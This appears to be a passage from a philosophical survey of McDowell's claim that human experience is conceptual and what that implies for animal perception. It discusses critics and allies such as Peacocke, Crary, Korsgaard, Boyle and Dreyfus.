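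McDowell put the puzzle most plainly in a 1999 lecture, "Experiencing the World", which Willaschek (2000) published in *Reason and Nature*. The puzzle comes from two thoughts that are both hard to give up. One is that our thinking can be right or wrong about the world only if it answers to what our senses take in, which the American philosopher W. V. Quine called facing "the tribunal of experience". The other is that a sense impression is a natural event, like a dent in wax, which doesn't count for or against anything. Quine himself took experience to be the irritation of nerve endings, so McDowell thought he had no right to call it a tribunal. Such events seem to have no place in what Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, the order in which one thing justifies another and doesn't merely cause it.

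If both thoughts were true, nobody could think about the world. This makes McDowell's worry deeper than the usual sceptical one. A sceptic asks whether the woman knows that there is a cat on the lawn, but assumes that she has a belief about the lawn that could be true or false.

McDowell rejects the idea that the senses supply raw material, which we have not yet thought about in any way, and that this material justifies our most basic beliefs. Sellars called this idea the Myth of the Given. In McDowell's version, the mistake is to suppose that something can give a person a reason even if taking it in draws on none of the capacities she uses in having reasons. He thinks that if a raw impact on the senses forces a belief on someone, it can at best excuse her for having the belief, without giving her grounds for it. Similarly, if a tornado picks up someone who has been banished from a town and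 drops her back in it, we wouldn't blame her for being there, but the tornado doesn't make it right for her to be there.

Davidson, by contrast, holds that only a belief can be a reason for a belief. On his view, the cat causes the woman's belief through her senses, but the belief is justified by how well it fits with everything else she believes. McDowell agrees that a bare impact can't justify anything. But he thinks that, on Davidson's view, beliefs support only one another and nothing outside them constrains them, so it becomes unclear why they are about the world. He also complains, in the lecture, that Davidson does nothing to explain why it seems so obvious that our beliefs answer to experience. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute Davidson, who could admit that he owes us an explanation and keep his view.

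### From human experience to animal perception

McDowell's own solution is that experience can justify beliefs because it already has conceptual content. The argument, with its consequence for animals, goes roughly like this:

1. Human experience gives people reasons for their beliefs and doesn't merely cause them.
2. Only something with conceptual content can give a person a reason for a belief.
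3. So human experience has conceptual content, and people's conceptual capacities are already at work in it, passively, before they judge anything.
4. Conceptual capacities belong only to subjects who can respond to reasons as such.
5. Other animals cannot respond to reasons as such.
6. So other animals' perception has no conceptual content, and differs in kind from human perception.

The word "passively" in step 3 needs explaining, because we normally think of concepts as things we use. When someone judges that there is a red cube in front of her, she exercises her concepts of red and of a cube together. When she merely sees a red cube, McDowell thinks the same conceptual capacities come into play in the same combination, but the cube brings them into play. He says that the capacities are "actualized" without being "exercised". She can't decide how things look to her, though she can decide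 whether to believe that they are that way. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal. Someone who knows about the illusion still sees them as unequal but doesn't believe that they are.

In a paper in Willaschek's volume, Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter uses a film hero to illustrate roughly how seeing relates to judging for McDowell. The hero has practised martial arts for years so that he could beat up villains when he chose to. Now the mere sight of a villain sets off his kicks before he has decided anything. The kicks are involuntary, but they come from a capacity whose normal use is voluntary.

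McDowell also thinks that, when all goes well, a person takes in a fact. The content of the woman's experience is that there is a cat on the lawn, and this content is itself a fact. She doesn't have to infer the cat's presence from a picture in her head. Robert Brandom asked why McDowell needs experiences at all, since the fact about the cat could justify her belief and the nerve impulses could cause it. McDowell answers that a fact can be the woman's reason only if it is available to her, and that its being available consists in her having the experience. The cat's presence is a normative reason for her belief even while her back is turned, and it can become her motivating reason when she turns round and sees the cat.

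Step 4 relies on McDowell's narrow use of "conceptual". A subject with conceptual capacities, in his sense, can ask whether something that inclines her to a belief is a good enough reason for it. Macdonald explains in *The Two Natures* that this involves being able to evaluate one's evidence and check one's beliefs for coherence. McDowell thinks that people acquire these abilities by learning a language. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, quotes McDowell's remark that human beings "are born mere animals", and become thinkers mainly through their initiation into language. A newborn baby therefore lacks conceptual capacities, as the dog does, so McDowell's distinction isn't quite one between species.

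McDowell has a further reason for thinking that a creature couldn't have just one or two experiences of the human kind. Sellars had argued that even a simple report like "this is green" depends on other knowledge, such as knowing in what lighting one can tell colours by looking. McDowell says the same about experience. When Michael Williams accused him of treating experiences as foundations on which all other knowledge rests, he replied that they are the final court of appeal for our beliefs about the world, but also depend on the view of the world we build on them. On this view, a creature couldn't see *that* the cat is on the lawn without knowing quite a lot of other things.

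Of the six steps, step 2 is the one that could undermine McDowell's whole account if it were false. Step 4 is largely a decision about how to use a word. Step 5 is a claim about what animals can do, and the puzzle about human experience doesn't support it. If somebody showed that chimpanzees can question their own evidence, McDowell's account of experience could still be correct, but chimpanzees would have to be classed with humans.

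### What McDowell does not deny

McDowell still calls it a plain fact that we share perception with other animals. In a passage Macdonald quotes, McDowell says that animals can have knowledge and that a cat's awareness of its prey really is awareness of the prey. He also thinks it obvious that animals feel pain and fear.

McDowell can let a cat know where a mouse is without any conceptual capacities and still avoid the Myth of the Given, because the Myth is a mistake about reasons. It arises when someone wants an experience to justify a belief, in a subject who can ask about justification, and also wants the experience not to depend on the capacities she would use in asking. Nobody makes that demand of the cat's experience. In a passage that Hanna (2011) quotes at the start of *The Myth of the Given and the Grip of the Given*, McDowell describes sensibility as a capacity to respond differently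 to different features of the environment, thanks to working senses, and says that we share it with non-rational animals. That capacity can be all the cat needs for its kind of knowledge.

McDowell describes the remaining difference using Hans-Georg Gadamer's distinction between living in an environment and having a world. An animal's environment presents it with problems and opportunities, and its biological needs determine what counts as a problem or an opportunity. For a fox chased by hounds, a gap in a hedge is a way out. A farmer running from a bull may see the gap in much the same way. But the next day, when the gap is neither a problem nor an opportunity for him, the farmer can still wonder who made it or whether it was there last week. Having a world, in Gadamer's sense, means being able to take this sort of interest in how things are, whatever one needs at the moment.

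McDowell doesn't take this to mean that the fox is an automaton, as Descartes thought animals were. He says that animals have a "proto-subjectivity" close enough to subjectivity to rule out Descartes's view, but that it is only an analogue of subjectivity. In his view, nothing has experience of an objective world unless it can also think of itself as having experiences, and he thinks both come with conceptual capacities.

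### The change of 2008

In the 1994 version, the content of an experience is the same as the content of a possible judgement, for example that there is a cat on the lawn. McDowell gave this up in "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008). Kalpokas (2019), in *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience*, lists two corrections McDowell made. He no longer thinks that experience has propositional content, meaning content of the form "that things are so", or that an experience must contain everything it allows someone to know without inference.

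McDowell's example is a cardinal, a red North American songbird. He can tell that a bird is a cardinal just by looking at it. Somebody who has never heard of cardinals might see the bird in exactly the same way and not know what it is. So the concept of a cardinal doesn't have to be part of McDowell's experience. The experience lets him know that the bird is a cardinal because he also has the ability to recognise cardinals.

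The two people share what McDowell calls intuitional content, after Kant's term for what the senses present to us. It includes the bird's colour, shape, size, position and movement, all presented together as belonging to one thing. It is the content of seeing the red bird, as opposed to seeing that the bird is red. To judge, the viewer has to pick out some aspect of what she sees, such as the colour, and combine it with something else in a thought. McDowell still calls the content conceptual because, he says, every aspect of it is already in a form that would let her pick it out and use it in a judgement, whether or not she ever does. He also follows Kant in holding that the unity of what we see has the same source as the unity of what we judge.

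This makes the contrast with animals harder to state. In 1994, McDowell could say that the woman sees that there is a bird on the branch, while the cat beside her takes in nothing of that form. On his 2008 view, neither takes in anything of that form. Both see a bird, and the difference lies in what the woman can do with what she sees and in whatever about her experience makes that possible. But, as Kalpokas reports, Tim Crane has pointed out that many of McDowell's opponents would accept this picture, because they also think that experience provides something people can then bring under concepts. If that is all the 2008 view amounts to, the cat's experience and the woman's could have the same content, which only the woman could conceptualise. McDowell has to insist that her experience has a different form before she makes any judgement, and he supports this with Kant's theory of unity, not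 with anything we could notice in the experience.

Geiger (2024), in *Intuitional Content or Avoiding the Myth of the Given*, raises a related problem. McDowell suggests that "animal" might describe the form in which the bird appears to us, and Geiger asks where such forms come from. If evolution gave them to us, it is unclear how our ability to see something as an animal differs from a dog's ability to see a cat. If we learn them with our language, they should be open to revision like everything else we learn, yet what we most basically see doesn't seem to change in this way. A child who finds out that a dolphin is not a fish learns to say something different, but the dolphin still looks the same.

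Kalpokas thinks McDowell should return to his earlier view because it explains more simply how experience gives us reasons. If I see that my neighbour's car is parked outside, I can infer from that content that my neighbour is at home. If I only see the car, something else has to connect my seeing it with my belief. McDowell has replied that reasons need not be propositional, but Kalpokas objects that he doesn't explain how this is possible. The reply also means that McDowell can no longer argue that dogs lack reasons because they have no thoughts of the form "that things are so". That argument assumes that all reasons are propositional, so his case now depends entirely on whether dogs can respond to reasons as such.

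### Peacocke's argument from shared content

Suppose a woman and a cat look at the same sloping roof. It seems natural to say that both see a surface at a certain angle and distance, and to mean exactly the same thing in each case. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, argues that we should take this literally. The cat has few concepts or none, so if the woman's experience shares some of its content with the cat's, then some of the content of human experience is not conceptual. Peacocke calls the denial of this the "hard line" and attributes it to McDowell, who accepts that animals perceive but has to say that the cat sees a sloping surface in a different sense from the woman.

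McDowell answered an earlier version of this argument, which he found in Gareth Evans, in *Mind and World*. He grants that people share animals' perceptual sensitivity to their surroundings, but says that people have it in a special form. We can describe the woman and the cat in the same words without committing ourselves to a common ingredient to which the woman adds concepts. This reply blocks a quick inference from "both see the roof" to "both have an experience with the same content". But it gives us no reason to believe in the special form, and the view Peacocke defends is still the natural one. Peacocke accepts that intuition won't settle the matter and that he has to answer the arguments for thinking that experience must be conceptual.

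One objection to McDowell is that people can see far more shades of colour than they have words for. He replies that someone can have a concept of a shade, which she might express by saying "that shade", as long as she could recognise it again, if only briefly. Peacocke objects, following Diana Raffman, that we can tell apart many more shades than we can remember. Besides, a shade already looks a particular way to someone the first time she sees it, when there is nothing for her to recognise.

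Peacocke also asks how anyone could learn the concept of a pyramid by being shown one. The learner's experience has to give her a good reason to apply the word "pyramid" to the object in front of her. But it can't already include the concept, or she wouldn't need the lesson. Peacocke concludes that she sees the shape nonconceptually. The 2008 change gives McDowell a better answer than he had before, since he can now treat the pyramid like the cardinal. But he still has to say that the learner's experience presents the shape in a conceptual form, so he and Peacocke still disagree about shapes in general.

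The most important exchange is about McDowell's argument that only conceptual content could provide a reason. McDowell holds that a rational thinker must be able to examine the link between an experience and the belief she bases on it, and he doesn't see how she could do so unless both had conceptual content. Peacocke agrees that she must be able to examine the link, but says she can do so by asking, "Is something's looking that way a reason for thinking that it's square?" Her question consists of concepts, but "that way" refers to a way of looking that does not. People can likewise think about a toothache without the toothache being made of concepts. Peacocke gives the same answer to the demand that people be able to state their reasons, since "I believe it's square because it looks that way" states a reason.

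McDowell responds that "that way" doesn't refer to anything here. He thinks it expresses how the thing looks, as "square" does in "it looks square", so someone who says "it looks that way" is already conceptualising the look. This response depends on his claim that we have a concept for every way things can look to us, and Peacocke's points about memory and first encounters cast doubt on that claim. Peacocke seems to me to have the better argument, at least in showing that a person could examine her experience critically without its being conceptual. If so, step 2 needs a different defence.

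Someone can reject McDowell's view of experience without accepting that animals and people share content. Hanna notes that philosophers who believe in nonconceptual content often say that animals and people can both have it, but not all do. Peacocke does, though he thinks McDowell is right on another point. Suppose a cat can see that three stones are in a line, and stops treating them as in a line if they look crooked from another angle. Peacocke doubts that the cat conceives of the line as an objective feature of the world if it could only find out about it by looking and remembering. A child who lays a stick along the stones to check shows that she does conceive of it that way, because she treats the line as something she could find out about in an open-ended range of ways.

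So Peacocke accepts much of the contrast between having an environment and having a world, but he thinks it is a difference in thought rather than perception. The cat's perceptions can be correct or incorrect about an objective world even if the cat has no conception of the world as objective. This position seems attractive to anyone who thinks the difference between the farmer and the fox is important but doubts that the gap in the hedge looks different to each of them.

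### Does McDowell make animals mindless?

Several critics think McDowell's view treats animals as mindless brutes. Crary's list includes Alasdair MacIntyre, Hubert Dreyfus, Richard Gaskin, Gerald Vision and Crispin Wright, who reviewed *Mind and World* in *Human Nature?* (1996). McDowell gave this reading some support by writing that biological forces immediately control what an animal does at any given moment. MacIntyre, who discusses dolphins at length in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), thinks philosophers who draw a single line between humans and all other animals overlook how much a dolphin differs from a crab.

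Dreyfus's complaint, in "Overcoming the Myth of the Mental" (2005), is as much about people as about animals. People do many things well without thinking about them, such as finding their way through a crowded room, and Dreyfus believes that in doing so they rely on perceptual skills they share with infants and the higher animals. He accuses McDowell of describing the upper floors of human knowledge and ignoring these skills, which are its ground floor. McDowell replied in "What Myth?" (2007) that he never meant that rational creatures are always reflecting. In his view, someone who crosses the room without a thought can still be exercising skills that belong to a rational life. He answers the argument from shared content in the same way, and this reply has the same limitation. It shows that human skills could differ in kind from animal ones, but not that they do.

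The charge that McDowell makes animals mindless is false if taken literally, because he credits them with awareness, knowledge, pain and fear. Crary agrees that the critics misrepresent him, and contrasts him with Richard Rorty, who compared the awareness of animals to the workings of computers and record changers. But she also thinks it is hard to see what is wrong with the criticism if we use only McDowell's own vocabulary. He has a rich set of terms for creatures that respond to reasons as such, but for other animals he has mostly terms like "proto-subjectivity", which imply that they have something similar to what we have but don't explain much about what it is.

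*Mind and World* contrasts explaining something by reasons with explaining it by laws of nature, which puts animal behaviour in the same category as the fall of a stone. McDowell corrects this in his reply to Macdonald, where he accepts that biology has its own way of explaining things, by their functions rather than by laws. He also allows that animals can have a second nature, meaning dispositions they acquire through upbringing or training, as a trained dog does. But he still thinks that science can explain what the trained dog does but not what people do when they respond to reasons as such.

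Macdonald doesn't see why the explanation should stop there. Functions can arise through learning as well as evolution, and they bring a kind of norm, since something with a function can fail to perform it. If this helps us understand the dog's training, it might also help us understand a child's education. McDowell answers that he never claimed to prove this impossible. He thinks the older view, that only humans respond freely to reasons, should stand until someone refutes it, and that only a general faith in science would lead anyone to expect a refutation. This is a reasonable way to defend a view one already holds, but it won't persuade a biologist who starts from the assumption that people are animals and that their abilities probably developed from those of other animals.

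### Crary's more flexible notion of a concept

Crary is broadly sympathetic to McDowell and wants to keep his claim that human awareness is entirely conceptual. She rejects the assumption, shared by most people on both sides of the debate, that this claim forces us to deny that animals have minds. She proposes using "concept" more flexibly than McDowell does, so that some animals have concepts even though they can't step back and question their reasons. In her view, dogs occupy "partial stages of rational development" and have correspondingly partial forms of freedom.

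This idea is appealing partly because it also fits children. Rorty claimed that concepts, knowledge and awareness all arrive together when a bright child is about four, without having existed before in even the most primitive form. That is hard to believe of any real child. If there are partial stages on the way to full rationality, a two-year-old can be at one of them, and it is natural to ask whether a dog could be too.

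Crary's evidence comes largely from people who have lived with dogs. The philosopher George Pitcher reports that when a strange dog came to stay, his dog Remus, who was older and thoroughly housetrained, walked up to the chair where Pitcher was sitting and urinated on the rug. Pitcher took this to be a protest. Crary also suggests that a dog that has become part of a household may be trustworthy, not merely predictable, and that we needn't assume people are being sentimental when they call a dog loyal.

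Stories like this one don't establish much by themselves. Dogs also urinate to mark territory or because they are anxious, and the arrival of a strange dog might well cause either. Pitcher's reading would be better supported if Remus did it only when Pitcher was there to see it, and stopped once the visitor had gone. Even then, a protest would show that Remus had a grievance and some idea of whom to direct it at, but not that he could ask himself whether the grievance was justified.

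McDowell could therefore accept most of what Crary says about dogs. He uses "conceptual" in a technical sense, and she can use it in another. But her proposal challenges his division between responsiveness to reasons as such and everything else, including what trained dogs do. If children pass through stages at which they respond to reasons only partly as such, then there are intermediate cases, and McDowell would need a further argument to show that no other animal is one of them.

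## The case for requiring an ability to step back from one's reasons

A rabbit sees a fox and runs. The fox is dangerous, danger is a reason to run, and the rabbit runs because of the danger. In "Conceptual Capacities in Perception" (2006), McDowell accepts this kind of description. He thinks that calling an animal's movement "fleeing" already makes sense of it in light of a reason for it. But he denies that a fleeing animal is, in general, responding to that reason as such.

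Hofmann, in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, quotes McDowell's account of what acting for a reason requires beyond an inclination to flee danger. The subject must be able to step back from her inclination and ask "whether the apparent danger is, here and now, a sufficient reason for fleeing". For example, a hiker who hears a rattlesnake may feel an urge to run. She can ask whether the snake is close enough to be a threat, or whether running would be more dangerous than standing still. If she decides that the rattle isn't a good enough reason to run, she may stay where she is even though she still feels afraid. A rabbit sometimes freezes instead of running, but McDowell would say that one inclination has replaced another, without the rabbit judging that it lacked sufficient reason to run.

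McDowell requires only the ability to step back from one's reasons, and the hiker needn't use it every time. Elsewhere he describes a walker who turns right at a fork because a signpost points that way. She doesn't have to tell herself that the signpost gives her a reason to turn. If someone later asks why she went right, she can mention the signpost, and her ability to give that answer may be the only evidence that she responded to a reason as such. Most adults therefore meet McDowell's version of strength four most of the time, even when they act without thinking.

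It is less clear whether someone must be able to step back from her reasons at the moment she acts. Someone running out of a burning theatre in a panic may be unable to ask whether she should be running. If she has to be able to step back at that moment, she isn't responding to the fire as a reason, and neither is anyone else who is frightened enough. If it is enough that she can step back when she is calmer, she meets the requirement, but it is harder to see what difference the ability makes to her running now.

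A defender can answer that an ability may affect what someone is doing even when she isn't using it. A toddler who pushes a bishop diagonally across a chessboard hasn't made a chess move. A chess player who absent-mindedly pushes it to the same square during a game has, because she knows how to play. The comparison shows that an unused ability can matter, but it doesn't show that the ability to step back from one's reasons does. Chess moves exist only because people invented the rules of chess, whereas a rabbit's fleeing doesn't depend on invented rules.

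### Why the ability might matter

McDowell connects responding to reasons as such with being responsible for what one thinks and does. If the hiker runs, she can be wrong to have treated the rattle as a good enough reason. We can ask her to defend what she did, and she might agree that she was silly to run, but a rabbit can't defend running or agree that it was a mistake.

Hofmann doubts that responsibility requires the ability to step back from one's reasons. He suggests that a creature can determine its own beliefs through competences that are sensitive to reasons, even if it can't think about reasons. If being responsible means being able to do otherwise, such competences might provide that ability too. A dog that usually stops chasing squirrels when it nears a road could have stopped this time. This reply seems good if responsibility only requires that the dog could have done something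 else. But McDowell is also interested in whether an agent can answer for what it did, and the dog's ability to stop at the road doesn't enable it to do so.

The second consideration is whose reason it is. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, finds three ways of ascribing thoughts and goals in McDowell's work. We speak of a thermometer only as if it had them. Animals really do have them, because they lead purposeful lives, but our words don't capture what the object of the thought is for the animal. Our words can capture this only for people who are at home in the space of reasons. Tumulty takes McDowell to hold that we give a reason *for which* someone acts, and not merely a reason *why* she does, only in this third case.

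On Tumulty's reading, the rabbit responds to danger without having a motivating reason. The 2006 remarks about fleeing don't obviously support such a substantial restriction. If the rabbit is trying to get away from a fox it has seen, the danger seems to be more than an explanation we supply from outside. McDowell could say that the rabbit has a motivating reason but doesn't recognise it as one. He would then be denying animals less than Tumulty's reading implies, and he would disagree less with people who stop at strength two.

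### Korsgaard on the distance that reflection creates

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian moral philosopher, reaches a similar view by starting from action. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she treats animals as real agents. An antelope perceives a lion as something to run from, and its instincts connect what it perceives with what it does. When the antelope runs, the movement is its own and not something that merely happens inside it. But Korsgaard thinks the antelope attends to the lion, not to the fact that the lion makes it want to run.

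A human being can be aware both that she is inclined to run and that the lion is what inclines her. Korsgaard thinks this awareness of the ground of an action creates a distance between the person and her inclination. The inclination no longer settles what she will do, because she can ask whether to act on it, and she needs some principle for deciding. Similarly, someone who notices that she is inclined to believe a rumour because it flatters her can refuse to believe it on that ground.

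In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard uses this idea to distinguish reason from intelligence. An animal uses intelligence to learn about the world, including what causes what and how to get things. Reason concerns whether the grounds of our own beliefs and actions are good ones. A dog that works out how to lift the latch on a gate shows intelligence, and a dog that could work out three latches would show more. Neither would have shown that it asks whether wanting to get out is a good enough reason to lift the latch. Sceptics who follow Korsgaard can therefore accept much evidence of intelligent animal behaviour without changing their minds.

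Korsgaard doesn't conclude that animals matter less. She argues in *Fellow Creatures* that people have duties to animals because things can be good or bad for an animal, whether or not it can reflect on its reasons.

Korsgaard's argument moves rather quickly from being aware of an inclination to being free to refuse it. A smoker can know that a craving is making her reach for the packet and still be unable to stop. Korsgaard can reply that the smoker at least faces the question whether to smoke, even if she fails to act on her answer. That reply is reasonable, but it means that being aware of a ground, being able to assess it and being able to act on the assessment are separate abilities, and an animal could conceivably have some without the others.

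People can also assess their own reasons without looking inward. Hofmann defines reflection as having beliefs about whether one's own attitudes are justified, and notes that such beliefs can come from testimony. If a friend persuades Samira that she has no good grounds for thinking her neighbour is a thief, Samira is reflecting on her belief even though her friend examined it. Perhaps what matters is being able to treat one's own belief as possibly badly supported, however one comes to do so.

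### Additive and transformative views

Matthew Boyle, who develops McDowell's ideas, argues in "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016) for a transformative view, on which having reason changes what perceiving and wanting are. He rejects additive views, which explain perceiving and wanting in terms that apply equally to people and dogs, and then explain reason as a further power that monitors and regulates our perceptions and desires. Korsgaard's talk of distance can suggest an additive view, on which each of us contains an ordinary animal that perceives and wants things and a judge that decides what to do about them.

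A comparison from Aristotle helps explain the second view. A plant and a wolf both feed, but the wolf feeds by noticing prey, wanting it and chasing it. It would be odd to describe this as plant feeding with hunting added. Similarly, Boyle thinks a person's perception and a dog's are both real perception, but of different kinds. The two kinds can still have much in common, just as some of the chemistry in a wolf's cells is the same as in a plant's.

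Boyle raises two problems for additive views, both modelled on familiar objections to Descartes's separation of mind and body. The first is about interaction. Suppose a woman wants a slice of cake. If her desire is only a push towards the cake, she can use reason to notice the push and either allow it or block it. But if she decides to eat the cake because it looks delicious, she sees something good about eating it and doesn't just let a push go ahead. Boyle thinks an additive theorist can't explain how a desire that has nothing to do with reason could, in the right way, become her reason for eating the cake.

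The second problem is about unity. If reason oversees an animal's perceptions and desires as a rider oversees a horse, it isn't clear why the overseer should say "I am hungry" when "it is hungry" would be just as accurate. A person doesn't learn that she is hungry by observing an animal she controls.

An additive theorist has a fairly good answer to the second problem. The same animal gets hungry and thinks about its hunger, and "I" refers to that animal. She can also deny that desires are mere pushes, even in dogs. If a dog already finds the cake attractive, a creature that can reflect has more than a push to reflect on. Boyle would ask how the dog's way of finding things attractive could fit so neatly with a power of reflection that the dog lacks. Still, his argument works much better against views that treat animal desires as blind than against views that give animals goals and a point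 of view.

It also matters how much reason is supposed to transform. Boyle and Evgenia Mylonaki edited a collection on this theme, and Longworth, in a review of *Reason in Nature* (2022), separates three claims about perception that the transformative idea could involve:

1. We can't fully understand human perception without fully understanding what it is to be human, and so without understanding human rationality.
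2. Particular features of human rationality place particular constraints on the form of human perception.
3. Some of the principles that govern human rationality also govern human perception.

The first claim is the weakest. Someone could accept it and still think that a woman and her dog see a cat in much the same way, because a full understanding of her seeing would include what she later does with it. The third claim most clearly implies that human perception is different in kind. Boyle defends a version of it in his chapter of the book, arguing that we must draw on the same conceptual capacities when we perceive things as when we make judgements about them.

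Longworth isn't convinced. McDowell argued that we *must* draw on concepts in perceiving because perception has to provide reasons, such as the fact that a cube is pink. But Boyle gives up the idea that perception provides reasons of this sort. He thinks perception simply presents the cube and its colour, and that we then judge the cube to be pink by using an ability to classify what we see. Longworth agrees, but points out that this means Boyle can't use McDowell's argument.

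Boyle suggests instead that concepts guide perceptual attention. Attending to a cube is different from attending to its colour, and understanding the difference between a thing and its features may help us do either. Longworth finds this very plausible, but thinks it may show only that concepts causally influence perception. Someone who knows about engines looks at different parts of a car from someone who doesn't, but it doesn't follow that the parts they both look at appear different to them. If concepts only direct our attention, an additive theorist can agree that reason has a large effect on human perception.

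### Infants

A one-year-old hears a key in the front door and crawls towards it because she expects her father. She can't ask herself whether the sound is a good enough reason to expect him. Hofmann distinguishes the "one-level view", on which all rationality involves reflection, from the "two-level view", on which some creatures respond to reasons without reflecting and reflection is a further achievement. He thinks small children make a strong initial case for the two-level view. Supporters of the one-level view have to describe what the child is doing in some other way.

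Hofmann uses an account by Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan to show how children could qualify. Roughly, someone believes something for a good reason if her belief is sustained by her competence to revise it if the reason stops being good enough. Suppose the door also rattles whenever the neighbours come home, and the child gradually stops expecting her father when she hears it. She seems to have some of this competence, and she can have it without any beliefs about reasons. A defender of McDowell will say that she is only tracking reasons, not responding to them as such. Hofmann replies that this restates the one-level view, and that its defenders still need to argue for it.

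The defender can also appeal to what the child will become, since McDowell expects her to acquire the ability as she learns to talk. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard says that infancy is a stage in the life of a rational being, so infants aren't a separate kind of creature that lacks reason. This explains why it seems wrong to classify a baby with adult rabbits. But if the baby is crawling to the door for a reason now, that can't be because she will be able to discuss her reasons later.

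A further difficulty concerns learning. As Tumulty points out, children can learn colour words only because they already respond to colours. A child who prefers red blocks to green ones, for example, gives a teacher something to work with. McDowell can accept this and still say that colours look different once the child has the concepts, and that "she prefers the red ones" doesn't yet capture the child's own view of the blocks.

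The abilities McDowell has in mind include being able to give one's experiences as reasons and having some idea of oneself as seeing the world from a particular place. On Tumulty's account, nobody fully has one of these abilities unless she more or less has the others. This helps to explain why McDowell doesn't account for rationality one ability at a time. But "more or less" allows for degrees, which fits Crary's idea that a child can be partway to full rationality.

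### People whose rational capacities never fully develop

Some people reach adulthood without mastering a language or learning to assess their reasons. The easiest answer about infants, that they will develop these abilities later, isn't available for these adults. Tumulty is mainly interested in people who have partly developed these abilities, and not in someone in a coma, for example.

Tumulty imagines a girl who drags her mother into a room where her brother is misbehaving. The girl evidently has some idea of what her mother will be able to see from there, and she is delighted to get him into trouble. Her family will naturally say that she wanted her mother to catch him, and they will mean it just as they would of anyone else. Tumulty stipulates that the girl never acquires all the abilities that McDowell requires.

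Tumulty argues that McDowell has to describe such a person's perception as he describes an animal's, even though she responds to distinctively human problems and opportunities. He can't say that she has animal perception with a little rationality added, because he rejects that account of human perception in general. He also can't easily add a third kind of perception between animal and rational perception. So he has to say that her family's descriptions are true but don't capture how things are for her. Tumulty admits that people who live with such a person will feel strong pressure to think otherwise.

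Tumulty defends McDowell by arguing that someone can be *in* the space of reasons without being *at home* in it. Mature speakers create and maintain the practices of a human family, such as telling tales on a brother, but others can take part in these practices without being able to maintain them. Tumulty compares these participants to permanent residents who aren't citizens. She adds that this is a claim in the philosophy of mind and doesn't limit what anyone morally owes them.

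This gives the girl a place in human life that a wild animal doesn't have, but it describes her relationships, and the original question was about her reason for fetching her mother. "To get her brother into trouble" still looks like the right answer. Tumulty also accepts that a non-human animal living a human communal life would, too, be in the space of reasons without being at home there. She leaves open whether any animal lives such a life, but many dog owners would say that their dogs do.

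Korsgaard answers differently. She thinks a person whose reason is impaired is still a rational being, who may have trouble functioning because of the impairment, while a dog functions perfectly well without reason. This has some merit, since a dog isn't a person with something missing. But her claim is about what kind of creature someone is, and two creatures of different kinds could still do a particular thing for the same sort of reason.

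### Skilled action without deliberation

Skilled adults present the opposite problem, because they can step back from their reasons but often do best when they don't. In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) describes a chess grandmaster who said that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes makes a move before he can take in the position. Dreyfus also cites Jean-Paul Sartre's description of running after a streetcar, in which the runner is aware only of the streetcar to be caught, not of an "I" chasing it.

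Dreyfus objects that experts perform worse when they monitor themselves, so a silent "I am doing this" can't accompany everything they do. He also rejects McDowell's claim that our conceptual capacities are "operative" even in unreflective action. Dreyfus calls this a category mistake, because people use a capacity only on some occasions, and a capacity they aren't using doesn't pervade what they are doing. For example, a woman who can speak Spanish isn't speaking it while she swims.

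In his reply, McDowell compares a woman in a park who catches a frisbee on the spur of the moment with a dog that catches one just as well. He says that the woman, unlike the dog, is putting into practice a concept of what she is doing, namely catching this. She doesn't have to think about it, but it matters that her catch is open to the question "Why did you do that?", even if her answer is that she just felt like it.

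McDowell also explains why self-monitoring can ruin a performance. Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees, became unable to make easy throws to first base once he started thinking about them. According to McDowell, Knoblauch tried to turn the small movements that make up a throw into separate things to do. Dreyfus accepts this about Knoblauch but still thinks that even noticing that things are going well can break an expert's flow.

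Dreyfus's objection is a problem for McDowell's claim that concepts shape everything people do. It is much less of a problem for the 2006 paper's requirement, which is only that the agent be able to step back. Dreyfus says that his absorbed activity is his own, and that he takes responsibility for it, because he can break it off. This brings him close to McDowell. But being able to break something off is a weaker ability than being able to ask whether one has a good enough reason for it. A dog can give up chasing a frisbee that is flying too high, so if breaking off were enough, dogs might qualify.

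The grandmaster is a harder case than the woman in the park. After the game he can probably explain why the move was good. But if his arm really moved before he had taken in the position, his explanation may be a justification he worked out afterwards, which had nothing to do with why he moved. McDowell could say that the grandmaster had seen more of the position than he realised, or that this move wasn't a response to a reason as such. The second answer weakens McDowell's view only slightly if such moves are rare, but Dreyfus thinks much of everyday life is like this.

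### A dispute about words and a dispute about agency

Part of the disagreement is about which creatures the word "reason" should apply to. Hofmann uses "rationality" for responding to normative reasons, and thinks small children and some animals probably have it. McDowell reserves "rational" for creatures that respond to reasons as such. Hofmann attributes to him the view that believing something for a reason always involves responding to that reason as a reason. But in 2006 McDowell deliberately worded his view to leave room for animals to respond to reasons in a lesser sense. Both can say that the rabbit ran because of the danger but couldn't ask whether the danger was reason enough to run. If they agreed about everything else, they could settle this part by using a different word for each ability.

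Those who require an ability to step back from one's reasons disagree about whether it creates a separate kind of agency. McDowell, Korsgaard and Boyle think it does. They hold that the ability affects what a hiker is doing even when she runs from a snake without thinking, so her running is only loosely like a rabbit's. The alternative is that there is one kind of agency, which comes in degrees. On that view, the hiker and the rabbit respond to danger in much the same way, but the hiker can also step back from her response and change it.

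Experiments can't settle this as directly as one might hope. McDowell accepts that people and animals share much of their biology, but he holds that this biology makes human perception possible without being part of it. In a 2012 paper, Boyle says we get the concept of a rational animal by reflecting on our own thinking, not by observing creatures as we would observe anything else. If so, finding that the same brain circuits make people and rabbits flee wouldn't refute either view.

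Evidence could still make one view more attractive. A sharp division between two kinds of agency is easier to believe in if the relevant abilities nearly always occur together. It would be harder to believe in if some creature could doubt its evidence but not its goals, or could notice that it had a poor reason for a belief without being able to say so. The ability to step back would then look more like several abilities than one, and different creatures could have different combinations of them.

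## The case that animals have reasons without full concepts

If the ability to step back from one's reasons is several abilities, an animal could lack all of them and still have a reason for what it does. Susan Hurley argued for this in "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003), and later combined that paper with her replies to critics in *Making Sense of Animals*. She claims that an animal can act on its perceptions and goals together, and that the reason is then the animal's own, not an observer's interpretation.

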